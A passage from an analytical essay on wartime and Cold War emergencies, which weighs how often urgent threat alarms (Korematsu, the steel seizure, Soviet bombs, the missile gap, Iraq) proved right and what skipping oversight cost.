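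The government withheld intelligence from the Supreme Court during the war. *Confession of Error*, which Katyal published in 2011 as acting Solicitor General, describes a report from the Office of Naval Intelligence. The report concluded that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans might be a threat and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Court as Solicitor General during the war, knew of the report but did not tell the justices. Government lawyers had warned that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence".

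Fahy also did not tell the justices that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Federal Communications Commission had discredited a central allegation, that Japanese Americans were signaling to enemy submarines by radio. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, tried to put this in a footnote to the government's brief. *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction* (Patel, 1984) reprints the drafts. At first the lawyers wrote that DeWitt's account conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". Fahy changed this to say that it conflicted with the department's "views", and the printed brief mentioned no conflict. According to Burling, the Commission had told DeWitt in detail that there was no illegal radio traffic.

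The urgency claim was a later addition to DeWitt's report. In 1982 a researcher, Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, found the only surviving copy of the original, from April 1943. *Hirabayashi v. US* (Schroeder, 1987), an appeals court opinion in a companion case, compares it with the published version. DeWitt had written that lack of time was not the problem, because he thought nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones, however long they took. War Department officials struck this out and inserted a sentence ending "time was of the essence". According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*, DeWitt at first refused to change a word. Once he gave in, officials burned the drafts and every copy of the original they could find.

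Korematsu asked a federal court to reopen his case in January 1983, and Judge Patel threw out the conviction the next year. She said nobody could know whether a full record would have changed the Supreme Court's decision. But in 1987 the appeals court held that knowing about the suppression would probably have profoundly affected the justices' reasoning. By then even the government's lawyers agreed that DeWitt had acted on his racial views and had made no military judgment about time, but they argued that the wartime justices should have worked this out.

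The majority did have some evidence of disloyalty. Black noted that about 5,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry had refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. But the government asked them only after forcing them from their homes, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have done in 1942. A commission that Congress set up in 1980 heard more than 720 witnesses and blamed the removal on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". The Los Angeles Times' *The truth about WWII internment* (2011) observed that Katyal's admission was, in one sense, hardly new.

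### The steel seizure

In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected President Harry Truman's claim of wartime necessity. American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union was about to strike over pay and union membership. On April 8 Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills. He reasoned that nearly all weapons needed steel, so a stoppage "would immediately jeopardize and imperil" the national defense (quoted in Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953, *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952*, a Labor Department study).

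To justify the seizure, Truman cited his constitutional powers but no particular statute. Congress had passed a law for such disputes, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let the government seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. Truman argued that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days at the government's request, and that the procedure was too slow to prevent a shutdown. He asked Congress to approve or disapprove of the seizure, and Congress did neither.

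The steel companies sued. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court held by six votes to three that the president had no power to take the mills. More than half a million workers walked out, and most stayed out until late July.

At first, Truman seemed to have exaggerated the risk of shortages. Before the long strike, Time's *Where's the Shortage?* reported that short stoppages had already reduced steel output by 2.5 million tons, yet some kinds were still hard to sell. Eight days after the ruling, Truman (1952) said in *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* that the country should be able to meet its "most critical military needs". The union and the companies had promised to cooperate in making steel for the troops. He still expected shortages in the wider defense program, including new atomic plants and equipment for allies.

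By July those shortages were real. The Army's largest shell-making plant closed, makers of munitions and military trucks warned of cutbacks, and the secretary of defense said that the defense program was "grinding to a halt". Herlihy and colleagues describe these effects but report no shortage of weapons at the front. Time's *The Next Five Months* reported that in civilian business the strike cleared out overloaded inventories, but left some car dealers who usually kept a 30-day supply with only three days' worth.

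Truman was therefore right that a long strike would hurt national defense, though he was wrong about how soon. The full warehouses in May were not a good enough reason to dismiss his warning altogether.

The Court did not necessarily cause the harm, because the president and Congress each still had a lawful way to try to end the strike. Several justices said that Congress could authorize a seizure, and Truman asked it to do so on June 10. The Senate refused, 47 to 32, and then voted 49 to 30 to request that he use the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman rejected that option because he thought a court order would be unfair to the workers and might not restart the mills, since a similar order had failed in the coal mines in 1950.

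The steel strike ended after the two sides compromised on union membership and the government let steel prices rise by an average of $5.65 a ton, about twice what price officials had earlier said the law allowed. The administration might have avoided some of the stoppage by offering more on prices in April, though the dispute over union membership would have remained.

The justices asked who had the authority to seize the mills, which they could decide without secret information or a judgment about how much steel the army needed. Jackson, who in *Korematsu* had seen little hope of courts testing claims of military necessity, joined the majority this time. He wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the president acts against its will.

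### The Truman Committee

Truman had earlier been on the other side of this argument. In March 1941, as a little-known senator from Missouri, he persuaded the Senate to set up a committee to investigate military contracts, with himself as chairman and a first budget of $15,000. After Pearl Harbor, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wanted the committee to suspend its work because answering its questions would take time away from the war. The committee continued anyway, and Truman led it until 1944.

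The senators started with the army's new training camps, where they found that poor planning and generous contracts had wasted large sums. They then investigated shortages of rubber and aluminum, quarrels between agencies, and the quality of what the armed forces were buying. In 1943 they reported that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had used false inspection records to pass defective aircraft engines, and that a steel company had faked tests on ship plate. Soldiers and sailors would have depended on those engines and ships, so the inspections were part of the war effort.

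People commonly credit the committee with saving $10 billion to $15 billion in a war that cost the United States about $300 billion. Nobody can verify the figure, because it depends on a guess about how much waste would have gone on without an inquiry. Contractors may also have become more careful for fear of a hearing, and those savings would have left no record. The bad engines are better evidence of the committee's value, because the plant had shipped them and the army's own inspectors had let them through.

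Truman kept the committee out of military strategy because he had read about a Civil War congressional committee that tried to direct generals, and he did not want to repeat its mistakes. He also accepted some secrecy. In 1943 the secretary of war asked him to drop questions about a huge, unexplained project, which was the atomic bomb, and he agreed. The committee examined contracts that were already under way and did not have to approve them first, so it rarely held up production and could still find out what the army had done.

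### Britain in 1940 and 1941

Britain's Parliament went further in May 1940 and brought down Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain in the middle of a war. Germany had invaded Norway in April, and British troops sent to help had to withdraw from the center of the country within weeks. The House of Commons debated the failure on May 7 and 8. Leo Amery, a member of Chamberlain's own party, told the government to go, quoting what Oliver Cromwell had told Parliament in 1653.

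Chamberlain won the vote that followed by 281 to 200, but his majority was normally more than 200. About forty of his usual supporters had voted against him and others had abstained. He tried to form a coalition, but the Labour Party would not join one under his leadership. Then, on May 10, Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Chamberlain thought for a few hours that the emergency was a reason for him to stay, until Kingsley Wood, one of his closest allies, told him he should resign. Winston Churchill became prime minister that evening.

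Few people now think that Parliament should have waited for a quieter moment to remove Chamberlain. Members had not worked out exactly who was to blame for Norway, and Churchill, who had run the navy during the campaign, bore much of the responsibility. But they knew that the government was fighting badly and that the country had alternatives, and that was enough for them to act. Churchill soon received powers that Chamberlain had never had. On May 22, Parliament took a single day to pass an act that gave ministers sweeping control over people and property, so removing a leader had not stopped it from acting quickly.

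British judges were much more cautious than members of Parliament. Under Defence Regulation 18B, the home secretary could detain people without trial if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile origins or associations. In 1940 he detained Robert Liversidge, a businessman serving in the Royal Air Force, who sued for false imprisonment and asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v Anderson*, in November 1941, four of the five judges in Britain's highest court ruled that the home secretary did not have to give reasons and needed only to believe that he had reasonable cause.

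Lord Atkin, the lone dissenter, complained of judges who "show themselves more executive minded than the executive". He had a strong point about the wording. The regulation first required only that the home secretary be "satisfied" about a person, but members of Parliament objected in 1939 and the government agreed to require reasonable cause instead. The majority's reading made that concession almost worthless. In 1980 another judge, Lord Diplock, said that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

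One defense of the majority is that other people were checking the home secretary. Detainees could take their objections to an advisory committee, and he had to tell Parliament every month how many people he was holding and how often he had rejected the committee's advice. The number held under the regulation peaked at about 1,400 in the summer of 1940. The committee recommended many releases, and most detainees were free well before the end of the war. Japanese Americans had no comparable committee when DeWitt ordered them out, and he removed eighty times as many people.

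### Should courts and legislatures defer?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, set out the case for deference to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that security and liberty often conflict, and that the executive is best placed to choose between them in an emergency because it can act quickly and keep secrets. Judges and legislators know less about the danger, and their hearings take time and may reveal information to the enemy. The executive will make mistakes, but Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think that judges, who live through the same panics, would make fewer.

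Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) with an example from hospitals. Emergency-room staff follow strict routines, such as checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion, because people under extreme time pressure make mistakes, and a mistake could kill the patient. Holmes thinks that governments should also follow rules in a crisis, and that officials who escape outside criticism will hold on to their errors for longer.

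Posner and Vermeule could answer that doctors write those routines for themselves, drawing on thousands of similar patients, with no judge in the emergency room. Wars are rarer and less alike, so a rule made for the last one may not fit the next. Before the steel dispute, for example, Congress had written a routine for strikes that endangered the nation, but the president had plausible reasons to think it would not work on this one.

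*Korematsu* is hard for defenders of deference to explain. The majority deferred because the executive supposedly had better information and no time to spare. The executive did have better information, but its lawyers withheld it, and DeWitt had never thought he was short of time. Posner and Vermeule might say that more skeptical justices would have heard the same misleading story, and Jackson's dissent supports that point. But the War Department rewrote DeWitt's report while the courts were hearing challenges to his orders, which suggests that officials feared what the justices would do with the original. They would have found the deception riskier if they had also expected questions under oath.

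The Truman Committee's findings support Holmes more directly. The committee inspected hurried work in the ordinary way and found the kinds of errors he would expect, along with some fraud. The army gained nothing from getting bad engines from Wright Aeronautical sooner.

With the Norway debate, Parliament changed the people in charge of the war and then gave them more power. This doesn't fit either theory very well, because Parliament neither followed an emergency routine nor deferred to the executive. It also didn't try to run the war itself. Defenders of a strong executive can accept this outcome, provided they also accept that somebody must be able to decide, during the emergency, that the executive is failing.

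*Liversidge* is Posner and Vermeule's best example, since the courts deferred and Britain did not become a dictatorship. But the home secretary still had to face an advisory committee and report to Parliament. Those who want courts to defer need to say who else will provide oversight.

### Expiry dates, rising majorities and later review

Lawmakers can let an executive act at once and still limit how long it acts alone, most simply by putting an expiry date on the power. Executive Order 9066 had no expiry date. The government did not formally declare that the order's authority had ended until 1976, as Patel records, and it backdated the end to December 31, 1946.

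That same year Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, partly because four emergencies were still in force, the earliest from the bank panic of 1933. Under the act, a president who declares an emergency must say which powers he is using, and the emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Each chamber must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. At first, majorities in both chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature.

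The National Emergencies Act has worked poorly as a limit on presidents. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress cannot take legally binding action without presenting it to the president. Congress amended the act in 1985, so to end an emergency it now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Presidents renew emergencies with a short notice, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has continued ever since. By 2025 presidents had declared more than eighty emergencies under the act, and over forty were still in force.

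For more than forty years neither chamber voted on ending an emergency, despite the six-month rule. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023 with a resolution that President Joe Biden signed. To avoid a vote on ending the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, the House passed a rule in 2025 under which the days left in that year's session did not count toward the deadline for considering a resolution.

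Most of the emergencies support economic sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, which Congress often favors, so the situation is less alarming than these numbers make it sound. But if an emergency can last for 47 years, the label is no longer much evidence of urgency. The act's expiry date fails largely because the official who wants the power also renews it.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. The powers would then end unless a majority in Congress voted to extend them for two months. A second two-month extension would require 60 percent of the vote, a third 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Almost everyone would vote yes just after an attack, but as the months passed, a president would need to persuade more of the opposition, and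 could only do so by showing that the danger remained. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60 percent for later ones.

Ackerman's plan has a weakness in a long war, because after six months just over a fifth of a legislature could strip the government of powers it still needed, or demand favors for keeping them. The rising majorities it requires would also have done little for Japanese Americans in the spring of 1942, because the removal was popular and DeWitt needed only a few months to carry it out. They might have shortened the time people spent in the camps.

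Ordinary expiry dates also work only if legislators use them. When Congress expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It then briefly extended the deadline and, in 2006, made fourteen of the provisions permanent. That may have been the right decision, and Congress at least had to debate it with four years of experience to draw on.

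Review afterwards causes the least delay, since it begins when the emergency is over or at least well under way, but it also helps the victims least. Congress apologized to the surviving Japanese American internees in 1988 and gave them $20,000 each, more than forty years after the camps closed. Later review also works only if the records survive. Officials tried to burn every copy of DeWitt's original report but missed one, which is how the courts learned what he had really written.

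## How often have survival alarms been right?

Americans were wrong about the missile gap, and War Department officials made up the claim that General DeWitt had no time for hearings. President Truman was right that a long steel strike would hurt national defense, but he expected the harm too soon. An alarm can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so four questions apply to each. Was the threat real? Was its size judged correctly? Was the deadline right? Did it help to skip deliberation, meaning the open weighing of evidence and alternatives before a decision?

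The table gives short answers for ten cases, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Case | Was the threat real? | Was its size right? | Was the deadline right? | Did skipping deliberation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air power, 1934–39 | Yes | Often too high | Roughly | Britain did not skip it |
| German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Plausible in 1939, mistaken by 1942 | Too high | No | Secrecy may have saved time, but in a race with nobody |
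| Disloyalty of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Barely | Far too high | No | No |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1946–49 | Yes | Too low, then too high | Too late by almost four years | No sign that it would have |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes | Roughly | Probably too early | Probably not |
| Steel strike, 1952 | Yes | Roughly | Too early by weeks | Unknown, because the Supreme Court stopped the seizure |
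| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet missiles yes, the gap no | Far too high | Too early by years | No, secrecy prolonged the error |
| "Window of vulnerability", 1976–83 | Partly | Too high | Too early by about a decade | Officials held a review, but a one-sided one |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–92 | Mostly not | Too high | No | Congress did not skip it |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 | Mostly not | Far too high | No | No |

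### Britain and the German air force

In November 1934 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the House of Commons that Germany's secret air force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year and nearly 50 percent stronger by the end of 1936. Stanley Baldwin replied for the government that Germany had less than half Britain's strength and that Britain would stay comfortably ahead. The following March, Hitler told British ministers that Germany had already caught up. In May Baldwin admitted to Parliament that his forecast had been completely wrong.

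Hitler was bluffing, much as Khrushchev later bluffed about missiles, and his air force still had far fewer combat-ready planes than Britain's. But Churchill was right that Germany was building a large air force and that Britain had only a few years to prepare. His estimates were often too high, and by the late 1930s so were the government's. In 1937 British planners expected a German air offensive to kill 600,000 people in sixty days. German bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war.

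Exaggerating the threat from German air power did harm. In September 1938 the German air force's own planners concluded that they could not defeat Britain from airfields in Germany. But British ministers feared a knockout blow from the air, which was one of their reasons for giving way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia at Munich that month. People usually inflate a threat to get a government to act, but here the inflated threat was an argument for giving in.

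Britain kept deliberating while it rearmed. Churchill made his case in open debate, and the cabinet argued over the air program every year. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, a lawyer in charge of coordinating defense, pressed the Air Ministry to put fighters ahead of heavy bombers. The air staff objected because it believed only bombers could deter bombers. Inskip was partly lucky, since he also wanted to save money. But the Royal Air Force won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with fighters, and it would probably have had fewer of them if the experts on the air staff had got their way.

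### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Nobody could rule that out, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists.

According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the German government decided against a full bomb program in June 1942. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons factories needed the workers and materials. The American program, the Manhattan Project, was only then starting to receive substantial funding.

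British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They made little effort to tell their American colleagues, and the Americans did not accept what they did say. The Americans sent their own team of scientists and soldiers, the Alsos mission, to follow the armies across Europe. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. In the last weeks of the war it found their best reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave in Haigerloch.

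The news changed very little. By then the United States had another enemy to use the bomb against. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because his reason for being there was gone, but hardly anyone followed him.

Roosevelt's decision still looks sound given what he knew. If Hitler had been the only leader with atomic bombs, the harm would have been so great that even a modest chance of that justified the Manhattan Project's cost, which peaked at about 0.4 percent of national income a year. Belfield thinks the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the Soviets caught up quickly only because they stole so much from it. The decade figure is a guess. But it seems clear that the project never deterred a German bomb, because Germany did not have one.

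### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb is a good example for people who worry about complacency. In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviets to produce one between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable. The agency repeated the forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviets tested a bomb.

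Steury (2005) points out in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts had become more precise but less accurate over three years of work. They reasoned mainly from the supply of uranium. Prewar surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the Western powers had bought most of the supply elsewhere, so analysts thought the Soviets could run at most a small reactor.

The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts noted this but concluded that the Soviets didn't have the ore for so large a program.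 In fact, the Soviets were mining low-grade ore in the Urals.

At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had made a much simpler and more accurate forecast, guessing that the Soviets would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. York (1975) notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Soviets took four years and six weeks from the first American test. By 1949 most officials had forgotten the scientists' forecast or had never heard it.

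The surprise led the agencies to overestimate the Soviets instead. In 1948 the CIA had thought that the Soviets would have at most 50 bombs in 1955. In August 1950, a year after the test, it estimated that they already had 25. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that they had no ready stockpile that year. That November the intelligence agencies warned that the Soviets might start a general war and that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. Garthoff found that in their worst-case estimates from these years, the agencies usually expected the Soviets to be able to attack in a year and a half or two years, and kept postponing the date as it approached.

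The most useful preparation for the Soviet bomb was a system to detect foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, pressed for one because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". According to the National Security Archive, a complicated Defense Department review from 1947 to 1949 ended with an interim network in routine operation by the spring of 1949. American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test that September. Strauss's alarm was right, and the review had not stopped the government from acting on it. But another six months of review could have left the United States without a working network when it was needed, so the impatience of people like Strauss was useful.

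### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a secret argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to be about 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller wanted a crash program to build it.

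The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, met over a weekend in late October 1949. All eight who were present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, although they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to strike back.

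On January 31, 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with his secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Commission to discuss the bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that "we have no choice". Six weeks later he ordered an all-out effort. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviets. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the confession definitely influenced that order.

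Strauss later said that Truman had decided just in time. He believed that if the United States had begun only after a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what would have happened if the United States had waited.

York began with the actual tests. The United States set off its first large hydrogen explosion, equal to 10 million tons of TNT, in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians as saying that the Soviets followed "a scant nine months" later. But York pointed out that the device the Soviets tested in August 1953 was a different kind of weapon. It got some of its energy from fusion but yielded only a few hundred thousand tons, probably less than the biggest American atomic bomb. The Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb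 until November 1955.

York then imagined that Truman had said no in 1950 and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. The United States would have detected the August 1953 test and started a crash program. The real program took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the first large explosion, so at the same pace the United States would have had its bomb by April 1956. York thought better computers and earlier research might have made it possible by September 1955. At worst, the United States would have tested a large hydrogen bomb about five months after the Soviets did. Building a large stockpile after a first test takes years, and the United States would have had its atomic bombs in the meantime.

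That was York's "worst plausible" case. He thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the American explosion they would not have known that a much better design existed or had its fallout to study. His argument for these later dates is weaker, because Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that his side had learned nothing useful from the fallout. But York's worst case does not depend on that argument, since it keeps the actual Soviet dates.

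Truman could also have replied that York was judging with hindsight. In January 1950 nobody could promise that the Soviets would need almost six years, and the government had just been wrong by four years about when they would have an atomic bomb, so Truman had good reason to distrust reassuring estimates.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took up York's argument in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He called Strauss's fear "almost surely nonsense" and accepted York's case on technical grounds. But he thought it politically unrealistic, because a president who had held back alone and then watched the Soviets succeed would have suffered terrible political damage. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly on the evidence he had.

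Bundy complained that Truman saw only two choices, to build the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible or to give it up alone. Two of Oppenheimer's colleagues, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They noted that a country could not get far without a test, which others could probably detect from outside. Bundy thought this proposal could have led to a ban on hydrogen bomb tests that would need no inspectors on Soviet soil and would let theoretical research continue. Nobody developed the idea or presented it to Truman.

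Secrecy was one reason for this. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, advised on the hydrogen bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. The scientific advisers kept quiet as instructed, while Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted the bomb, sent the president a 5,000-word brief. Truman hurried the decision to get ahead of public discussion. Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites York's remark that the side with the weaker formal position had won.

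Stalin would probably have refused a ban on the hydrogen bomb, and Bundy did not claim otherwise. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. But offering a ban would have delayed the American program very little, because until the spring of 1951 nobody in the United States knew how to make the bomb work.

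### The window of vulnerability

After the missile gap, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. In 1964 the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have between 400 and 700 ICBMs in mid-1970, but they had 1,371. Even the Air Force, whose forecasts were usually the highest, had expected no more than 900. Garthoff thinks these low estimates helped cause the next alarm.

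In 1976, under pressure from critics who said it was underestimating the Soviets, the CIA let outside experts review its secret data. One panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Another panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The name Team B now usually refers to Pipes's panel.

The warning that followed was that by the early 1980s, Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles in their silos, and that the new American missiles would not be ready until the middle of the decade or later, leaving a "window of vulnerability". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reported that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, expected five to seven dangerous years.

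After the Cold War, researchers could compare the estimates with Soviet documents. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a senior Soviet defense official. A missile's accuracy is usually measured as the distance from the target within which half of its warheads land. In the mid-1970s American agencies estimated this distance at about 470 meters for the newest Soviet missiles, and after Team B they revised it to about 400. The Soviet documents give 650 to 700. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the outside review increased the error.

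The estimates for the next group of missiles were off by a similar proportion. They put the miss distance at 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners reckoned on 350 to 400. These errors matter because a warhead's power to destroy a buried silo falls roughly with the square of the miss distance. An analyst who assumes 250 meters when the true figure is 375 will rate the warhead more than twice as deadly as it is. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviets in 1991 had barely reached the silo-destroying ability that American intelligence had credited them with ten years earlier.

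Even if the Soviets had reached it sooner, an attack would have been suicidal, because American submarines and bombers would have survived. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was practically impossible. The report more or less ended the debate about the window of vulnerability, but the weapons programs that the alarm had encouraged continued.

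Pipes always maintained that his panel had been right about Soviet strategy. Soviet war plans were indeed offensive, but a general who plans to strike hard if war comes may still want to avoid one. Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest that the Soviets were aiming for a first strike. They had spent heavily on missiles that could survive an attack and be launched afterward.

Team B was an outside review, so it is an awkward case for people who favor such reviews. The members of the Pipes panel already believed that the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. If the agency had also invited people who thought it was too alarmed, the two groups could have checked each other's arguments.

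### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build "fifth generation" computers, which would run many processors at once and reason from stored knowledge. Stanford AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might dominate computing and that American power was at stake.

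The Pentagon's research agency responded with Strategic Computing, a program on which it spent about $1 billion in ten years. After holding hearings, Congress passed a law in 1984 that reduced the antitrust damages companies could face for doing research together if they reported their joint ventures to the government.

The Japanese project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working machines, but ordinary processors had improved so fast that few people wanted special ones, and the ministry gave the software away. Japanese companies were beating American ones in the 1980s in memory chips, which they made more cheaply and reliably, but not in AI. The alarm about AI did little harm, and the change in antitrust law was modest and arguably sensible even without a Japanese threat.

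### Iraqi weapons

President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof that Iraq was dangerous, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. Days earlier, the intelligence agencies had concluded, in an estimate they prepared in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. Congress authorized war less than two weeks after the estimate came out.

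United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November and carried out about 700 inspections. On March 7, 2003, the head of the nuclear inspectors, Mohamed ElBaradei, said they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said he needed months rather than years to finish the main remaining tasks. The invasion began less than two weeks later. By the end of 2004 an American search team had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

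The officials who raised the alarm had some reason to be suspicious. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had discovered a nuclear program much further along than analysts had thought. Iraq let inspectors return in 2002 only because an invasion seemed likely. This is a good argument for threatening force to get inspectors in, but it does not explain why the United States could not wait for their results. The best answer at the time was that an army could not stay in the desert indefinitely and that Iraq would stop cooperating once the army left. That was a real drawback of waiting, but Blix was asking for months, and a nuclear weapon was years away even according to the intelligence estimate.

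### Why there is no success rate

The threat was at least partly real in six of the table's ten cases, and only the warnings about German air power got the deadline even roughly right. We can infer almost nothing from these fractions about how often survival alarms are right in general.

People choose which alarms to study, and they tend to choose famous mistakes. Belfield picked the German bomb and the missile gap as cautionary tales, though he acknowledges that governments have sometimes judged their rivals correctly, perhaps in the race to build battleships before the First World War, and have sometimes been too relaxed. Nobody has a complete list of alarms, and it isn't obvious how to make one, since the missile gap could count as one alarm or as twenty speeches and reports.

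Looking only at alarms also leaves out dangers that nobody warned about. During the debate over the SALT II arms control treaty, a critic of the arms buildup wrote in The New York Review of Books that twenty years of predictions about the Soviet military threat had been "consistently exaggerated". But in the 1960s, part of that same period, the intelligence agencies forecast about half as many Soviet missiles as there turned out to be. The agencies also agreed in 1962 that the Soviets probably would not put missiles in Cuba.

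A danger that somebody averts can look like a false alarm. If Britain's fighters had deterred Hitler from attacking in 1940, many people would now think Churchill had exaggerated. This is partly true of Iraq, which the inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had done much to disarm. But records sometimes show that the danger failed to materialize for other reasons. Germany gave up on the bomb because it would have taken too much time and labor, without knowing about the Manhattan Project, and the Soviets built only a handful of their first ICBMs because the missile was cumbersome.

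An alarm can also help create the threat it warns of. Garthoff faults American analysts for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans depended partly on what the United States did. The Soviets made the same kind of mistake. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program, but according to Belfield, the Soviets assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

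The errors are also related to each other. Analysts who had missed the Soviet bomb overestimated the Soviet stockpile the next year. After the embarrassment of the missile gap, their estimates were too low in the 1960s, then too high again in the 1970s. They underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Someone judging the next alarm might learn more from the direction of the last big mistake than from an average over eighty years.

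Even with a reliable success rate, a government would still need to compare the harm that acting on an alarm could prevent with the harm it would cause. Suppose that one alarm in ten is right, and that acting on a true alarm prevents fifty times as much harm as acting causes. Then the government should act every time, even though it will look foolish nine times out of ten. Smoke detectors work on this principle. Defenders of the survival argument can fairly say that a careful country should expect to have many false alarms in its history.

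That defense works best for responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. It justifies warning radars, a network to detect nuclear tests, and money for research, all of which a government can have without silencing anyone. It is much weaker when the response is a war or the removal of 112,000 people, because a false alarm then does enormous harm.

### Real threats and the case for dropping oversight

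Despite these problems, some patterns are clear enough to be worth watching for. People who raise alarms are usually better at identifying a rival than at judging its strength. They knew that Germany was rearming and that the Soviet Union would build bombs and missiles, but they were much less accurate about numbers and dates, with errors in both directions.

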